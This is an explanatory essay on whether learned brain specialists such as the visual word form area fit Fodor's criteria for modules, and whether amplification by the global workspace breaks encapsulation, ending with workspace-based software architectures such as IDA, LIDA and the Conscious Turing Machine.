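A specialist that can work while the workspace is busy might be inborn or learned at school. Fodor's marks of a module include its own place in the brain, a characteristic way of breaking down, and a set timetable of development. These three fit most easily with a system that matures by an internal programme. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith challenged that picture in *Beyond Modularity* (1992). She proposed that infants start with inborn biases, such as a tendency to attend to faces or speech, and that modules form gradually as the child develops. If she is right, an adult may have a specialised and fairly isolated system that no newborn has.

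### From effort to skill

Her proposal suits global workspace theory, because Baars had already suggested that many specialists are skills that practice has made unconscious. In reading, these include identifying letters and words, moving the eyes, matching letters to sounds, and working out grammar and meaning. A beginner has to attend to several of these tasks, while a fluent reader notices almost none of them. In the theory, the beginner combines the steps through the workspace, and practice then strengthens direct routes between the specialists, as it did in Dehaene's Stroop simulation.

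Baars adds that a skill becomes automatic only if the task is consistent and predictable, and that its components then often begin to behave as a single unit. Langer and Imber (1979) gave people a letter-coding task. After a few trials, participants said they were no longer conscious of doing it, could not report how many steps it had, and became worse at judging their own performance. Limited central access can result from a little practice, so it is not evidence that a system is inborn.

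Turning a page upside down can reverse the change, because the letters b, d, p and q become hard to tell apart. Readers then consciously use the rest of the word to decide between them. In "newspaper", for example, they can tell from "news" that the next letter must be a p. Baars thinks ordinary reading uses such clues too, but unconsciously.

These observations show that practice can make a process meet some of Fodor's criteria, but not whether a learned skill acquires its own area of the brain. The best evidence on that question comes from reading. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and until recently few people could read, so natural selection cannot have produced a module for reading.

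### The visual word form area

Fluent readers nevertheless all use much the same small patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area. Dehaene (2013) points out in *Inside the Letterbox* that it becomes active whether people are reading Japanese, Hebrew, English or Italian. Hannagan (2015) adds that its location is also much the same across fonts and even across senses, as when blind people read Braille by touch.

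Some of what the area stores must come from experience. Dehaene's lecture slides at the Collège de France (2006) report that it responds more to words than to strings of consonants, so it has adapted to the spelling patterns of the reader's language. In *Reading in the brain*, Dehaene proposes that it does this with a series of detectors. The earliest respond to contrasts and bars, and later ones to fragments of letters, letters in one case, letters in either case, pairs of letters, and finally short words and common parts of words. The last few kinds of detector require experience with a particular script.

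Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explained the area's constant location in 2007 with their *neuronal recycling* hypothesis. They suppose that evolution has already organised much of the cortex before a child starts to learn a cultural skill. The skill has to take over circuits whose existing job is similar enough and which can still change. Reading takes over circuits that recognise the shapes of objects and keeps some of their limitations, because learning never completely erases the older organisation. The hypothesis predicts that reading will develop in the same place in everybody, and that the older uses of this cortex may suffer.

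### Adults who learned late or not at all

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues tested these predictions by scanning 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had never attended school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Most earlier studies compared schooled with unschooled people, so they could not separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Eleven of the schooled participants had social and economic backgrounds similar to those of the illiterate participants.

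The participants looked at faces, houses, tools, checkerboards and strings of letters while watching for a star. In a separate run, they followed short instructions to do a sum or press a button. When the instructions were spoken, the areas for calculation and hand movement responded equally in all the groups, so it is unlikely that the illiterates were paying less attention or understanding less. When the instructions were written, these areas did not respond in the illiterates, but in good readers they responded as strongly as they did to speech.

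The word area's response to letters increased with reading speed. At the spot that responded most to writing in each person, reading speed accounted for 46.5% of the variation in response between people. This relationship also held among the 32 people who had never been to school, so early schooling cannot explain it. The response rose sharply from illiterates to people who had learned to read as adults, then levelled off, which suggests that modest reading skill is enough to establish the area.

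In illiterate people, the area responded to faces, tools and checkerboards, and it responded more strongly to faces than it did in literate people of similar background. The recycling hypothesis predicts such a decline with literacy, but the decline was small. Each person's peak response to faces did not change with reading skill, and responses declined only in the cortex some distance around that peak. Across all 63 people, the decline at the word area itself was not statistically reliable.

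The loss of response to faces was clearer in people who had learned to read as children than in those who had learned as adults. Nearly all the other effects of reading appeared in both groups. But the adult learners also used a wider network in both hemispheres, including parietal areas that other studies link to slow, effortful reading. This fits Baars's account of practice, and Dehaene and colleagues compare it to the reading network of young children, which is broad at first and later narrows to the word area. They caution that the adult learners read only moderately well, so differences between them and the early learners may reflect less practice rather than a later start. The study also compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned to read.

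Learning to read also affected other specialists. The first visual area, V1, responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards in good readers, probably because lines of print are horizontal. An area that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. Learning one skill can therefore change specialists that serve other skills, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each specialist matures by its own programme.

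### Wiring that comes before reading

People look directly at both words and faces, so the need for circuits that recognise small shapes in the centre of the gaze cannot alone explain why reading doesn't take over the cortex that recognises faces. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, argue that the explanation is connections to other parts of the brain. They analysed scans of 40 newborns, taken within a week of birth, and of 40 adults, measuring how strongly regions were connected by how closely their activity rose and fell together while the person was resting.

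In the newborns, the future word area was more strongly connected to the language regions than the future face and scene areas were. It was also more strongly connected to the language regions than to nearby regions that process speech sounds or serve many kinds of task. The newborns' pattern of connections was similar to that of the adults, except that in adults the word area was also more strongly connected to the language regions than the areas for recognising objects were. In newborns, this was true only when Li and colleagues looked separately at the parts of the language network that include Broca's and Wernicke's areas.

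Newborns cannot read, so the researchers had to place outlines of the adult areas on their brains, and nobody knows where these babies' word areas later formed. A longitudinal study that Li and colleagues describe partly fills this gap by using each child's connections at age five, before they could read, to predict where their word area would be at age eight. At five, the children's cortex did not yet respond selectively to letters, but unlike the newborns, they had already seen plenty of writing. Together, the two studies are good evidence that early connections help determine where the area forms.

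*Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (2026) used brain imaging during the first months of school to compare pre-readers with beginning readers as they matched words. Beginning readers had stronger connections to the emerging word area, whereas pre-readers had a larger share of their connections in a region further back, which may process letters only as shapes. Neither group showed a link between the word area and the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, although older children do.

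The link with Broca's area seems to strengthen over many years. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that the link appeared at about six, when reading lessons usually begin, and grew steadily until 20, the oldest age in the sample. The area's preference for words, however, settles at about 12. These dates do not fully agree with the findings in newborns, but some of the disagreement may arise because one study measured connections at rest and another during a word task.

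### Losing reading alone

A learned specialist can also break down on its own. People with pure alexia have great difficulty reading, even words they have just written, while their speech and writing remain largely normal.

The clearest case is a patient whom Raphaël Gaillard, Cohen, Dehaene and others studied before and after surgery. Before it, he read normally, and imaging showed the usual separate areas for words, faces, houses and tools. Surgeons then removed a small part of the cortex that responded to words. Afterwards he had a severe reading problem but could still recognise faces and objects. The Collège de France slides plot his reading times for words of two to nine letters. After surgery, his reading time rose with each additional letter, as if he had to identify the letters one by one.

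The evidence is unusually strong because the researchers had measured the same person's reading beforehand and knew which tissue was missing. It shows that a specialist can be damaged separately without being inborn, so a learned specialist can meet Fodor's criterion of characteristic breakdown.

Workspace theory would also predict the patient's slow reading. If the specialist that recognises whole words is gone, other specialists can still identify letters, and the workspace can put them together one step at a time. But any theory that includes effortful control would predict the same.

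### One region, several jobs

In *Neural reuse*, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson (2010) disputes the idea, encouraged by the reading studies, that each skill has its own patch of cortex, even if experience decides which one. He argues that evolution and development constantly put existing circuits to new uses while keeping the old uses, so new abilities come mainly from new combinations of existing parts. He presents this alongside Dehaene's recycling hypothesis, which differs in emphasis because it concerns how a cultural skill takes over cortex in one person's lifetime and may weaken what that cortex did before.

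According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson presents evidence that most cortical regions of any size are active in tasks from different domains. Broca's area, for example, is involved in recognising actions and imagining movements as well as producing speech. Researchers therefore cannot match mental systems to regions one to one, and the encyclopedia concludes that these systems are usually spread over overlapping networks.

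The imaging evidence is limited because a scanner averages activity over a small volume of tissue containing many thousands of neurons, so two specialists with separate but intermingled neurons would look like one shared region. Activity in a region during a task also does not prove that the task needs the region. Some specialists may therefore still have dedicated circuits, but these objections do not restore the general rule that each specialist has its own region.

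Reuse also matters to workspace theory because two specialists that share a circuit may be unable to use it at the same time, a kind of conflict that Dehaene and Naccache allow for. When two tasks interfere, the cause may therefore be a shared specialist rather than the workspace's limited capacity. Researchers who want to use interference as evidence for a workspace need tasks that are unlikely to compete for the same specialists, such as judging a number on a screen and judging the pitch of a tone.

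### Open over years, closed at the moment

A system can adapt to its surroundings for years, through schooling for example, and still be encapsulated. Philosophers call a system *diachronically* open if experience can change it over time, and *synchronically* open if the person's beliefs can influence it while it is working.

Suppose someone receives notes from a friend in which "b" and "d" are swapped. Even after being told the rule, they would probably still see "bog" as "bog" and have to work out that it means "dog". After months of such notes, they might read them fluently. In that case, the specialist process that handles their reading would have learned the rule over months, though it could not apply it on the first day.

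The Müller-Lyer illusion seems to work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that susceptibility to it varies with age as well as culture, and that preadolescent children are usually more susceptible than adults of the same culture. McCauley and Henrich add that experience may change vision in this way only during a critical period in childhood, so the findings do not show that experience can change an adult's visual system, even over years. Reading is different, because adults who learn to read do acquire a word area.

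The philosopher Gabriel Segal proposed the diachronic module, which develops within inborn limits but takes a different form in different surroundings. His model is language. In Noam Chomsky's theory, all children have the same universal grammar, but each learns the language spoken around them. Vision might similarly have a few settings that depend on what a child sees. The proposal fits reading less well, since people probably don't have inborn settings for alphabets.

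A specialist could learn from the workspace and still be encapsulated. For example, a teacher's correction would become conscious and be broadcast to the reading specialist as input. The specialist would store what it learned and later consult only its own store. Evidence that consciousness helps people learn a skill is therefore not evidence that their beliefs affect the skill when they use it.

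One result from Dehaene and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a specialist is open to outside information while it is working. When literate people had to decide whether a spoken sound was a real word, their visual word area became active, although the task did not require spelling. It did not become active when they only listened to sentences. Signals from the speech system can evidently reach the visual word area. But the experiment does not show that these signals change how the area processes a word the person is seeing, which a test of encapsulation would have to examine.

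### Place, damage and timetable

Global workspace theory does not require each specialist to have its own place in the brain, and Baars explicitly allows functions to be spread widely through the cortex. Dehaene's neuronal version requires fairly stable connections between the workspace and each specialist, so that the workspace can favour one over its rivals, as in the Stroop simulation. It still does not require a separate region for each specialist. The word area has a stable location, but it does not meet Fodor's criterion on a strict reading because it also responds to faces, tools and, in some tasks, speech.

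The theory also does not require that each specialist can be lost separately. If one injury removed both reading and the recognition of tools because they shared a circuit, the theory's account of competition and broadcast would be unaffected. The theory would be undermined if losing one specialist usually disabled all the others, because it assumes that specialists can work in parallel. Pure alexia is evidence against this kind of general dependence. Cases like this also help researchers discover which specialists people have.

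The evidence is clearly against a fixed developmental timetable for all specialists, because the word area appears when a person learns to read, whether at six or at forty. Its early connections explain why it appears in much the same place in different readers, and its rapid emergence suggests that learning follows a fairly regular course once it begins.

Of all the marks, this one would also do the most damage to the theory if it were required. The theory could still explain how practice makes a task effortless if practice only connected inborn specialists to one another, as in Dehaene's 1998 simulation. But reading shows that practice also changes what individual specialists can do, so a theory that required an inborn timetable would have to exclude one of its best examples. Getting all its abilities from training does not make an artificial specialist less suitable for a workspace.

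## Whether amplification by the workspace breaks encapsulation (since 2001)

A specialist that develops through years of learning, such as the visual word form area, could still be encapsulated whenever it operates. Global neuronal workspace theory seems to rule this out. According to Dehaene and Naccache, people become conscious of a content only when top-down signals from the workspace amplify the neurons that represent it. If those signals bring in information from the rest of the mind, no encapsulated specialist could supply a conscious content. Yet people are very often conscious of faces, colours and spoken words, which are the products of Fodor's best candidates for modules.

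Whether amplification by the workspace breaks encapsulation depends on what the signals do to the specialist. A signal that only strengthens or prolongs its activity adds no information about the world, but a signal that favours one answer over another may add some.

### Amplification and ignition

Dehaene and Naccache describe conscious access as a loop. Workspace neurons strengthen the neurons in a specialist, which in turn help keep the workspace neurons active. The loop takes time to form, and their model implies at least about 100 milliseconds of stable amplification. They therefore predict two thresholds for stimulus duration. A stimulus above the lower threshold evokes specific activity that can pass through many specialists without the person noticing, but the person sees the stimulus only above the higher threshold, when the activity lasts long enough to close the loop.

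Dehaene and Naccache illustrate this with a small simulated network, a chain of processors in which one has two-way connections with a workspace. A short burst of input travelled down the whole chain but activated the workspace only weakly. A slightly longer burst switched both the workspace and the processors into lasting activity. They offer the network only as an aid to intuition, but recordings from monkeys show a similar contrast. Neurons that respond to faces fire for about 50 milliseconds after a brief masked face, and for up to 350 milliseconds after an equally brief face with no mask.

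In *Masking, subliminal reading, and the mechanisms of conscious access*, Dehaene uses electrical recordings at the scalp to date the sudden switch, called ignition, to about 270 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. Del Cul's experiment varied the delay between a digit and its mask. Masking left two early responses, at about 100 and 167 milliseconds, essentially intact except at the shortest delay, though it reduced another at about 140 milliseconds. Only the P3, a wave that peaked at about 370 milliseconds, showed the same jump as people's reports. At a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, only the size of the P3 distinguished trials where people saw the digit from trials where they missed it, though this comparison included only nine people.

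The attentional blink, which prevents awareness in a different way, gave a similar result. Responses at 96 and 180 milliseconds were the same for words that people saw and words they missed, then diverged abruptly. People's ratings of how visible the word was also clustered at the two ends of the scale.

If these dates are right, a specialist has a quarter of a second to work on a stimulus before ignition can affect it.

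### Words that people could not see

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) reported the best-known measurements of what amplification might do to a specialist, in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*. Fifteen people lay in a scanner, and another 12 wore electrodes on the scalp. Participants watched a continuous stream of masks and blank screens in which four-letter French nouns appeared for 29 milliseconds, and silently named any word they saw. They could read a word when blank screens came just before and after it, but not when masks replaced those blanks. Control trials had the same sequences without the words, so the researchers could subtract the activity that the masks produced.

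People detected 90.2% of the visible words and 0.7% of the masked ones. They reported a word on 0.2% of the trials without one. Afterwards they recognised 85.9% of the visible words from a list, but claimed to recognise masked words hardly more often than words they had never been shown (7.1% against 6.0%). When they had to pick the masked word from a pair, they were right 52.9% of the time, not reliably better than guessing.

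The masked words still activated part of the reading network, but the activity shrank from one stage to the next.

| Area in the left hemisphere | Activity for masked words, as a share of that for visible words |
|---|---|
| Extrastriate cortex (early vision) | 19.0% |
| Fusiform gyrus (site of the visual word form area) | 8.6% |
| Precentral cortex (near the motor areas) | 5.2% |

The scalp recordings were consistent with the scanner results. The first response to a masked word was about 23% as large as for a visible word, and the next was about 8% as large. Visible words also activated parietal, prefrontal and cingulate areas, and strengthened the correlation between activity in the fusiform gyrus and some frontal areas.

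In a second experiment, with ten people, a masked word reduced the fusiform response to the same word shown visibly just afterwards, even when the two were in different cases. The word specialist had therefore identified the letters without a conscious broadcast.

Descending amplification could explain the roughly twelvefold difference in fusiform activity between seen and unseen words, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that neurons responding to the masks may instead inhibit those responding to the word. The gradual decline across the three areas suggests that masking weakens the signal early and again at each later stage. Some of the distant activity may come from the silent naming, which people could do only for words they saw. Because a scanner's signal extends over several seconds, it mixes a specialist's first response with any later boost.

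So the study does not establish how much of the difference comes from the workspace. It also measured how strongly the word specialist responded, whereas encapsulation concerns whether outside information can change which word the specialist settles on.

### Gain and bias

Suppose a friend sends a handwritten postcard in which "cl" looks much like "d", so one word could be "day" or "clay". The reader's word specialist gives "day" a strength of 0.6 and "clay" 0.5, because "day" is more common. The reader also knows that the friend has taken up pottery.

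| Signal from the workspace | "day" | "clay" | Stronger reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | "day" |
| Doubles both readings | 1.20 | 1.00 | "day" |
| Multiplies "clay" by 1.5 and leaves "day" alone | 0.60 | 0.75 | "clay" |

Doubling both readings is a uniform gain, which can never reverse the specialist's order, because multiplying two numbers by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. It can make the choice more reliable, though, without using anything the reader knows. If noise makes the outcome vary, and the chance of settling on "day" is 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), where d is the gap between the readings, then doubling widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 and raises the chance from 73% to 88%.

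Strengthening only "clay" is a bias towards one content. Here knowledge about pottery has reversed the answer, so the specialist is not encapsulated. The bias is limited because it works by multiplication, so a reading that the ink does not support at all stays at a strength of zero.

Dehaene's 1998 simulation could have favoured a whole specialist or particular answers within one, since every input unit had its own sum of descending signals. To master the Stroop task, however, the workspace only had to favour the units for ink colour over the units for words. This bias between two specialists does not change how either one ranks its answers. The theory's explanation of effortful tasks therefore does not require signals that break encapsulation.

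The theory's explanation of conscious access requires a bias towards one content. Dehaene and Naccache hold that the workspace amplifies the neurons that represent the conscious content, while the other workspace neurons are inhibited. The bias is harmless if the word specialist already favours that content, because boosting "day" only reinforces the existing ranking. But Dehaene and Naccache also suppose that current goals, rewards and context help determine which pattern takes hold in the workspace. The reader's knowledge about pottery could therefore let "clay" win, and the resulting boost would raise "clay" above "day" in the word specialist itself.

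Fodor's defenders might answer that the specialist has finished by then, and that the workspace is choosing between copies of its results. Fodor's central systems choose among the results of perception in this way. But this answer does not fit the neuronal version of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache say that information already present in a specialist does not have to be represented again elsewhere, because amplification makes it available in its original format. The specialist's own activity is then part of the conscious state, and anything that helps to select the conscious content also changes that activity.

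### Counting the broadcast as input

A broadcast counts as input to a specialist that it sets to work on a new job, such as turning the head of the woman at the party. But Baars and colleagues add that the receivers send signals back to the source, which refresh it and lead to an increasingly focused exchange. These signals do not count as the source's input, because it is already working on the stimulus when they arrive.

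Baars and colleagues estimate that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds. If each cycle counted as a separate job with a new input, a specialist might still qualify as encapsulated, but so would a system that looked up everything a person knew, one fact per cycle.

The philosopher Clarke made a more careful proposal in 2021, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He suggests that mental imagery can affect what enters a perceptual module through a visual buffer, a temporary store for images, without adding anything to the module's own database. The reader of the postcard might likewise imagine a "c" and an "l", look again for the gap between them, and so give the word specialist a better image. This is plausible when people have time for a second look, but less plausible for a word that has left the screen, since Dehaene and Naccache estimate that unattended images fade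 from such buffers within a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds.

### Attention before the specialist starts

The workspace might instead influence a specialist in advance, by directing attention to a stimulus that the specialist then processes alone. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn allows that attention affects perception but denies that this makes perception penetrable. The timing experiments by Naccache and colleagues fit his view, because a cue about when the target would appear came before the prime. The claim that a conscious instruction can set up a route for processing stimuli the person never notices also fits, because the instruction takes effect before the stimuli appear.

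*Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* proposes a general framework in which top-down influences gate unconscious processing. Because participants may have glimpsed the masked words, the paper also reports an experiment that compared each person's priming effect with how well they could identify those words. People who identified the words better did not show more priming. The relation was negative, though some of the lowest identification scores may have come from people who could tell the words apart but mixed up the responses.

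Attention can break encapsulation even when it acts before the stimulus appears. If the reader of the postcard expects to see "clay", the detectors for "clay" may already be more active when the word comes into view, and the expectation can reverse the result as easily as a later signal could. Preparation preserves encapsulation only if it selects a place, a moment or a type of stimulus without favoring any of the possible answers. Naccache's cues met this condition because they showed people when to look but not which number would appear.

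Preparation also cannot fully explain amplification, because the signals that are supposed to make a word conscious arrive at around 270 milliseconds, well after the visual system first responds.

### Closed at first, open later

The timing suggests that a specialist may process the first wave of signals by itself and become open to the rest of the mind only once ignition begins. Recordings from inside the skull support this. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* reports usable data from 176 sites in ten patients with implanted electrodes. The patients could judge the emotional tone of visible words (d′ of 2.24) but were at chance with masked ones (0.02). The paper reports that masked words evoked activity in several areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds. Visible words went on to evoke lasting activity and synchrony between distant areas.

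*Neural repetition suppression in ventral occipito temporal cortex* reports a similar sequence in the areas that process words. Repeating a word first reduced activity there whether or not people were aware of it. Activity then varied with whether people could report the word. Awareness changed the size of the repetition effect only after 300 milliseconds. The information the specialist retained from the earlier word therefore seems to interact late with what the person consciously saw.

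Some effects of context on speech perception must also occur late. In an experiment by Warren and Warren (1970), a noise replaced the first sound of a word ending in "eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence ended "is on the axle" and "peel" if it ended "is on the orange". The deciding word comes after the noise, so it cannot have affected the initial processing of the sound. The experiments Baars cites on the ambiguous word "rose" are also consistent with late effects, since context did not affect its meanings for the first few hundred milliseconds.

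The recordings show that early processing does not depend on whether the stimulus later becomes conscious, but not whether it is affected by the person's prior beliefs, which the workspace could already have broadcast. To test that, researchers would have to change people's beliefs and look for a difference in the first 200 milliseconds. The late effects need not come from the workspace. A specialist for word meanings could link "wheel" to "axle" directly, as it may link "money" to "bank".

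A specialist that is closed to information from the rest of the mind for a quarter of a second does not meet Fodor's condition of encapsulation if it opens to that information before it has finished its work. It would still give Fodor much of what he wanted from encapsulation, which was to keep an animal from simply seeing whatever it hopes to see.

### Does knowledge change what people see?

The simplest way to end the conflict is to deny that human specialists are encapsulated. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that perceptual and linguistic systems rarely have the features of a module. Part of his evidence is that one sense can affect another, as in the McGurk effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter brushes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in synchrony, and the rubber hand comes to seem real. A single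 system with a narrow subject is unlikely to take in all the information this illusion depends on. Such cases are good evidence against strict encapsulation, but they don't show whether beliefs and goals can affect perception.

In another of Prinz's cases, a cough replaces the "s" in "legislatures" and listeners still hear the missing sound. This is weak evidence against encapsulation, because only one English word fits the remaining sounds, and a language system could find it in its own vocabulary. "Wheel" and "peel" are better examples, since the vocabulary contains both and so can't settle which one the listener hears.

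Many psychologists have reported still stronger effects, in which desirable objects looked closer, ambiguous figures looked like whichever interpretation would bring a reward, and a target looked farther away to people who had to throw a heavy ball at it. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl replied in 2016 that such results may reflect judgement, memory or attention. People who throw a heavy ball may judge the target to be farther away because it is harder to hit. In support of this reading, a follow-up by Woods and colleagues (2009) found no effect of effort when the instructions asked people to report only how far away the target looked. Golfers who are playing well may report larger holes because they attend to the hole more closely, and things look larger when people attend to them.

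This critique is strong because almost all the disputed experiments rely on people's reports, which can reflect what people conclude as well as how things look to them. But it addresses the experiments one at a time, so it weakens the evidence that beliefs affect perception without establishing the general claim that they never do, which a single sound counterexample would refute.

Critics such as the psychologist Gary Lupyan also object to the appeal to attention, because attention may be one way that goals and knowledge affect perception. Attending to a golf hole's location increases gain, strengthening everything there, which is compatible with encapsulation. But attention to a particular colour or word creates a bias towards one answer, and this bias still relies on outside information even if it is called attention.

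Some philosophers now defend modules that are partly open. In 2020, E. J. Green proposed that cognition can influence perception, but only within strict limits. A descending signal that only multiplies the strength of existing readings, and so cannot create new ones, would be limited in roughly this way.

Supporters of *predictive processing* go further in the other direction. They hold that higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones, and that only the prediction errors travel upwards. Andy Clark infers that perception depends on knowledge throughout. But Zoe Drayson points out that a level could be affected by the level directly above it without being affected by all the levels above that. Jakob Hohwy suggests that beliefs change perception only when the input is noisy or uncertain. This would explain why a reader's expectations can make an untidy "day" look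 like "clay", while measuring the lines does not correct the Müller-Lyer illusion.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is also evidence about amplification. A viewer can attend to the two lines and be fully conscious of them while knowing from measurement that they are equal. If amplification delivered everything else that was conscious to the visual system, this knowledge should weaken or remove the illusion. The illusion persists, so at least in this case the amplifying signals keep the figure conscious without conveying that the lines are equal.

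### The 2025 adversarial test

Amplification can threaten encapsulation only if ignition happens as the theory describes. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested this against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with how a system's parts causally affect one another as a whole and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. Proponents of both theories and a neutral consortium agreed on the design and registered their predictions in advance. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images for different lengths of time while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, implanted electrodes.

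The workspace theorists predicted that prefrontal cortex would ignite when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, because what a person is conscious of changes both times. Ferrante and colleagues found that ignition was generally absent when the image disappeared. They also found that prefrontal cortex carried information about only some features of the images. These results are a serious problem for the theory, because its proponents had agreed to the prediction.

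Other results were more favourable to global workspace theory. Inferior frontal cortex contained information about what people saw, and frontal and early visual areas synchronised their activity in ways that depended on the content. Earlier recordings from monkeys, which Baars and colleagues cite, had found that when each eye received a different image, most of the sampled neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex followed the one the animal perceived. The rival theory also failed a test, because areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised while an image remained in view. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025), which led the project, concludes that the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

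Defenders of the rival theory go too far when they infer that consciousness requires neither prefrontal cortex nor a broadcast. People may not have noticed an image disappearing as an event in its own right, especially if their task gave them no reason to attend to it. The experiment also used only visible images, so it does not overturn the difference between seen and unseen words. But workspace theorists cannot rely too heavily on the claim that people did not notice the change, because they could use it to explain away any missing ignition.

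The synchrony between frontal and visual areas suggests that they exchange signals while a person sees something, but it doesn't show which way the signals travel or whether they change what the visual areas compute. If people can become conscious of some contents without ignition, encapsulated specialists could supply those contents. This would remove part of the conflict between encapsulation and global workspace theory, but it would mean abandoning the theory's claim that consciousness requires ignition.

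### How encapsulated human specialists are

Strict encapsulation probably does not hold as a general rule in human perception. Vision, touch and hearing affect one another in ways that are hard to attribute to one system with a single store, and context can settle which of two words a person hears. Pain seems even more open, since expectations appear to influence it and placebos can relieve it. But the view that perception has no encapsulation has even less support. The evidence fits specialists that start processing largely independently of the person's current beliefs, exchange some information with neighbours, and allow limited influence from elsewhere when the stimulus is ambiguous. Many of them may be wide-scope encapsulated, in Carruthers's sense.

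None of this conflicts with global workspace theory, and the neuronal version even requires specialists to be somewhat open to outside signals. A specialist must be able to receive descending signals to enter the loop that makes its contents conscious. A signal that amplifies all of the specialist's activity equally is enough for this and does not violate encapsulation. Encapsulation is violated if context decides between two readings and the workspace then boosts the winner within the specialist. In a psychological version of the theory, where the workspace holds copies of the specialists' results, context could decide between readings without changing the specialists.

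The specialists most cut off from the workspace are poor models for those that supply conscious contents. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments in which people reached for objects that an illusion made look larger or smaller than they were. Their fingers opened to nearly the correct width, although they consciously saw the wrong size. The visual pathway that guides the hand had the accurate measurement, but the person could not become conscious of it. When people had to wait briefly after the object disappeared, their grip became less accurate and began to follow the illusion.

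## Specialists in systems built with a workspace (since 1999)

Experiments on people often don't show what information a specialist can use while it works. Anyone who builds a workspace has to decide this, because a program can use only the information its designer gives it access to. Builders have made very different choices, and their specialists include small pieces of hand-written code, networks trained on pictures or text, and the patches of a single image.

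### Codelets

In 1999, Stan Franklin and Arthur Graesser published a software agent based on Baars's theory. A related agent, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), found sailors new posts at the end of each tour of duty, a job for which the US Navy employed about 300 people. IDA exchanged emails with sailors in ordinary English, negotiated with them and settled on a post that met both their requirements and the Navy's. Franklin reports in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* that IDA matched the performance of the Navy's staff.

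IDA's specialists were *codelets*, small pieces of code that ran independently and each did one simple task. Franklin divided IDA's cycle of activity into nine steps. If a sailor asked for a post near Norfolk, the main ones would go roughly like this:

1. Perceptual codelets search the email for features they recognise, such as place names, and activate the matching concepts.
2. Short-lived buffers store this interpretation, and IDA uses it to retrieve related memories, such as the sailor's earlier requests.
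3. Attention codelets watch the buffers for anything new, unexpected or relevant to a goal. Those that find something team up with the codelets that carry the information, and these coalitions compete.
4. One coalition wins, and IDA broadcasts its content to every codelet.
5. Codelets that can use the content respond. One that lists vacancies by port could fill in "Norfolk" and start work. IDA then chooses a single action.

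Perceptions and memories meet in the buffers before any broadcast, so attention codelets read information that is already shared. Messages gather support in a similar way in the smaller workspaces that Baars suggested as an answer to his Threshold Paradox.

Most codelets meet several of Fodor's criteria. Each has a narrow task, starts automatically when the right situation occurs, and uses only its own instructions and the store it monitors. But IDA also creates specialists while running. Each action produces a codelet that checks the result, and each voluntary decision produces one that looks for anything relevant to the decision's goal. This second codelet has to judge only relevance to that goal, not relevance in general, which Fodor thought no encapsulated system could judge.

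Franklin's IDA combines codelets with a single long-term memory for facts and events on every subject, which is a horizontal faculty in Fodor's sense. IDA's success shows that the whole design can do a skilled job, but finding out how much the workspace contributed would require comparing IDA with a version that lacks the broadcast.

IDA's successor, LIDA, kept the codelets and added learning. Each broadcast can update what the system knows about objects, events and skills. Franklin had already sketched part of this for IDA, in which a concept becomes easier to recognise each time it appears in a broadcast. He estimated that a new acquaintance would appear in some 3,000 conscious moments during a ten-minute conversation, but in only a dozen or so during a handshake at a party. A perceptual specialist could learn from the workspace in this way and still consult only its own store when it next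 recognised a face.

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, used simulated areas of cortex as specialists. They controlled a simulated robot that was surrounded by three coloured cylinders and could see only one at a time. The robot's reflexes might favour turning right. Before it moved, the workspace would broadcast its situation to several areas, which worked out what it would see after the turn. If that was a red cylinder, and a component modelled on the amygdala gave red a negative value, the robot would consider turning left instead. These areas are hard to describe as encapsulated, because each broadcast changes what they compute next and their results feed the following broadcast.

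### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum set out a formal model in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2022). Their model has ten million or more processors, each with its own program and memory. At every clock tick, each processor submits a chunk of information with a rating of its importance. The workspace holds only one chunk, so the chunks compete in a knockout tournament, which takes 24 rounds for ten million processors.

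Each match is random, weighted by the ratings. Suppose four processors rate their chunks 4, 3, 2 and 1. The chunk rated 4 beats the one rated 3 with probability 4/7 and takes their combined rating of 7 into the final, where it faces a chunk with a combined rating of 3. It wins the tournament with probability 4/7 × 7/10, or 40%, which is its share of all the ratings. Any other arrangement of the matches would give it the same probability.

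This rule makes the Threshold Paradox less severe. A chunk that no other processor supports has a small chance of being broadcast, and the processors that can use it may then respond. The rule does not specify how a processor should rate its own chunk, so the question of relevance, which Shanahan and Baars also left open, remains.

After each tournament, every processor receives the winning chunk. At first, processors communicate only in this way. But if one processor repeatedly gives useful answers to another's broadcasts, the two form a direct link and can exchange information without the workspace. The Blums use these links to explain practice. A person learning to ride a bicycle needs broadcasts to coordinate the relevant processors, but riding becomes largely unconscious once those processors have formed links.

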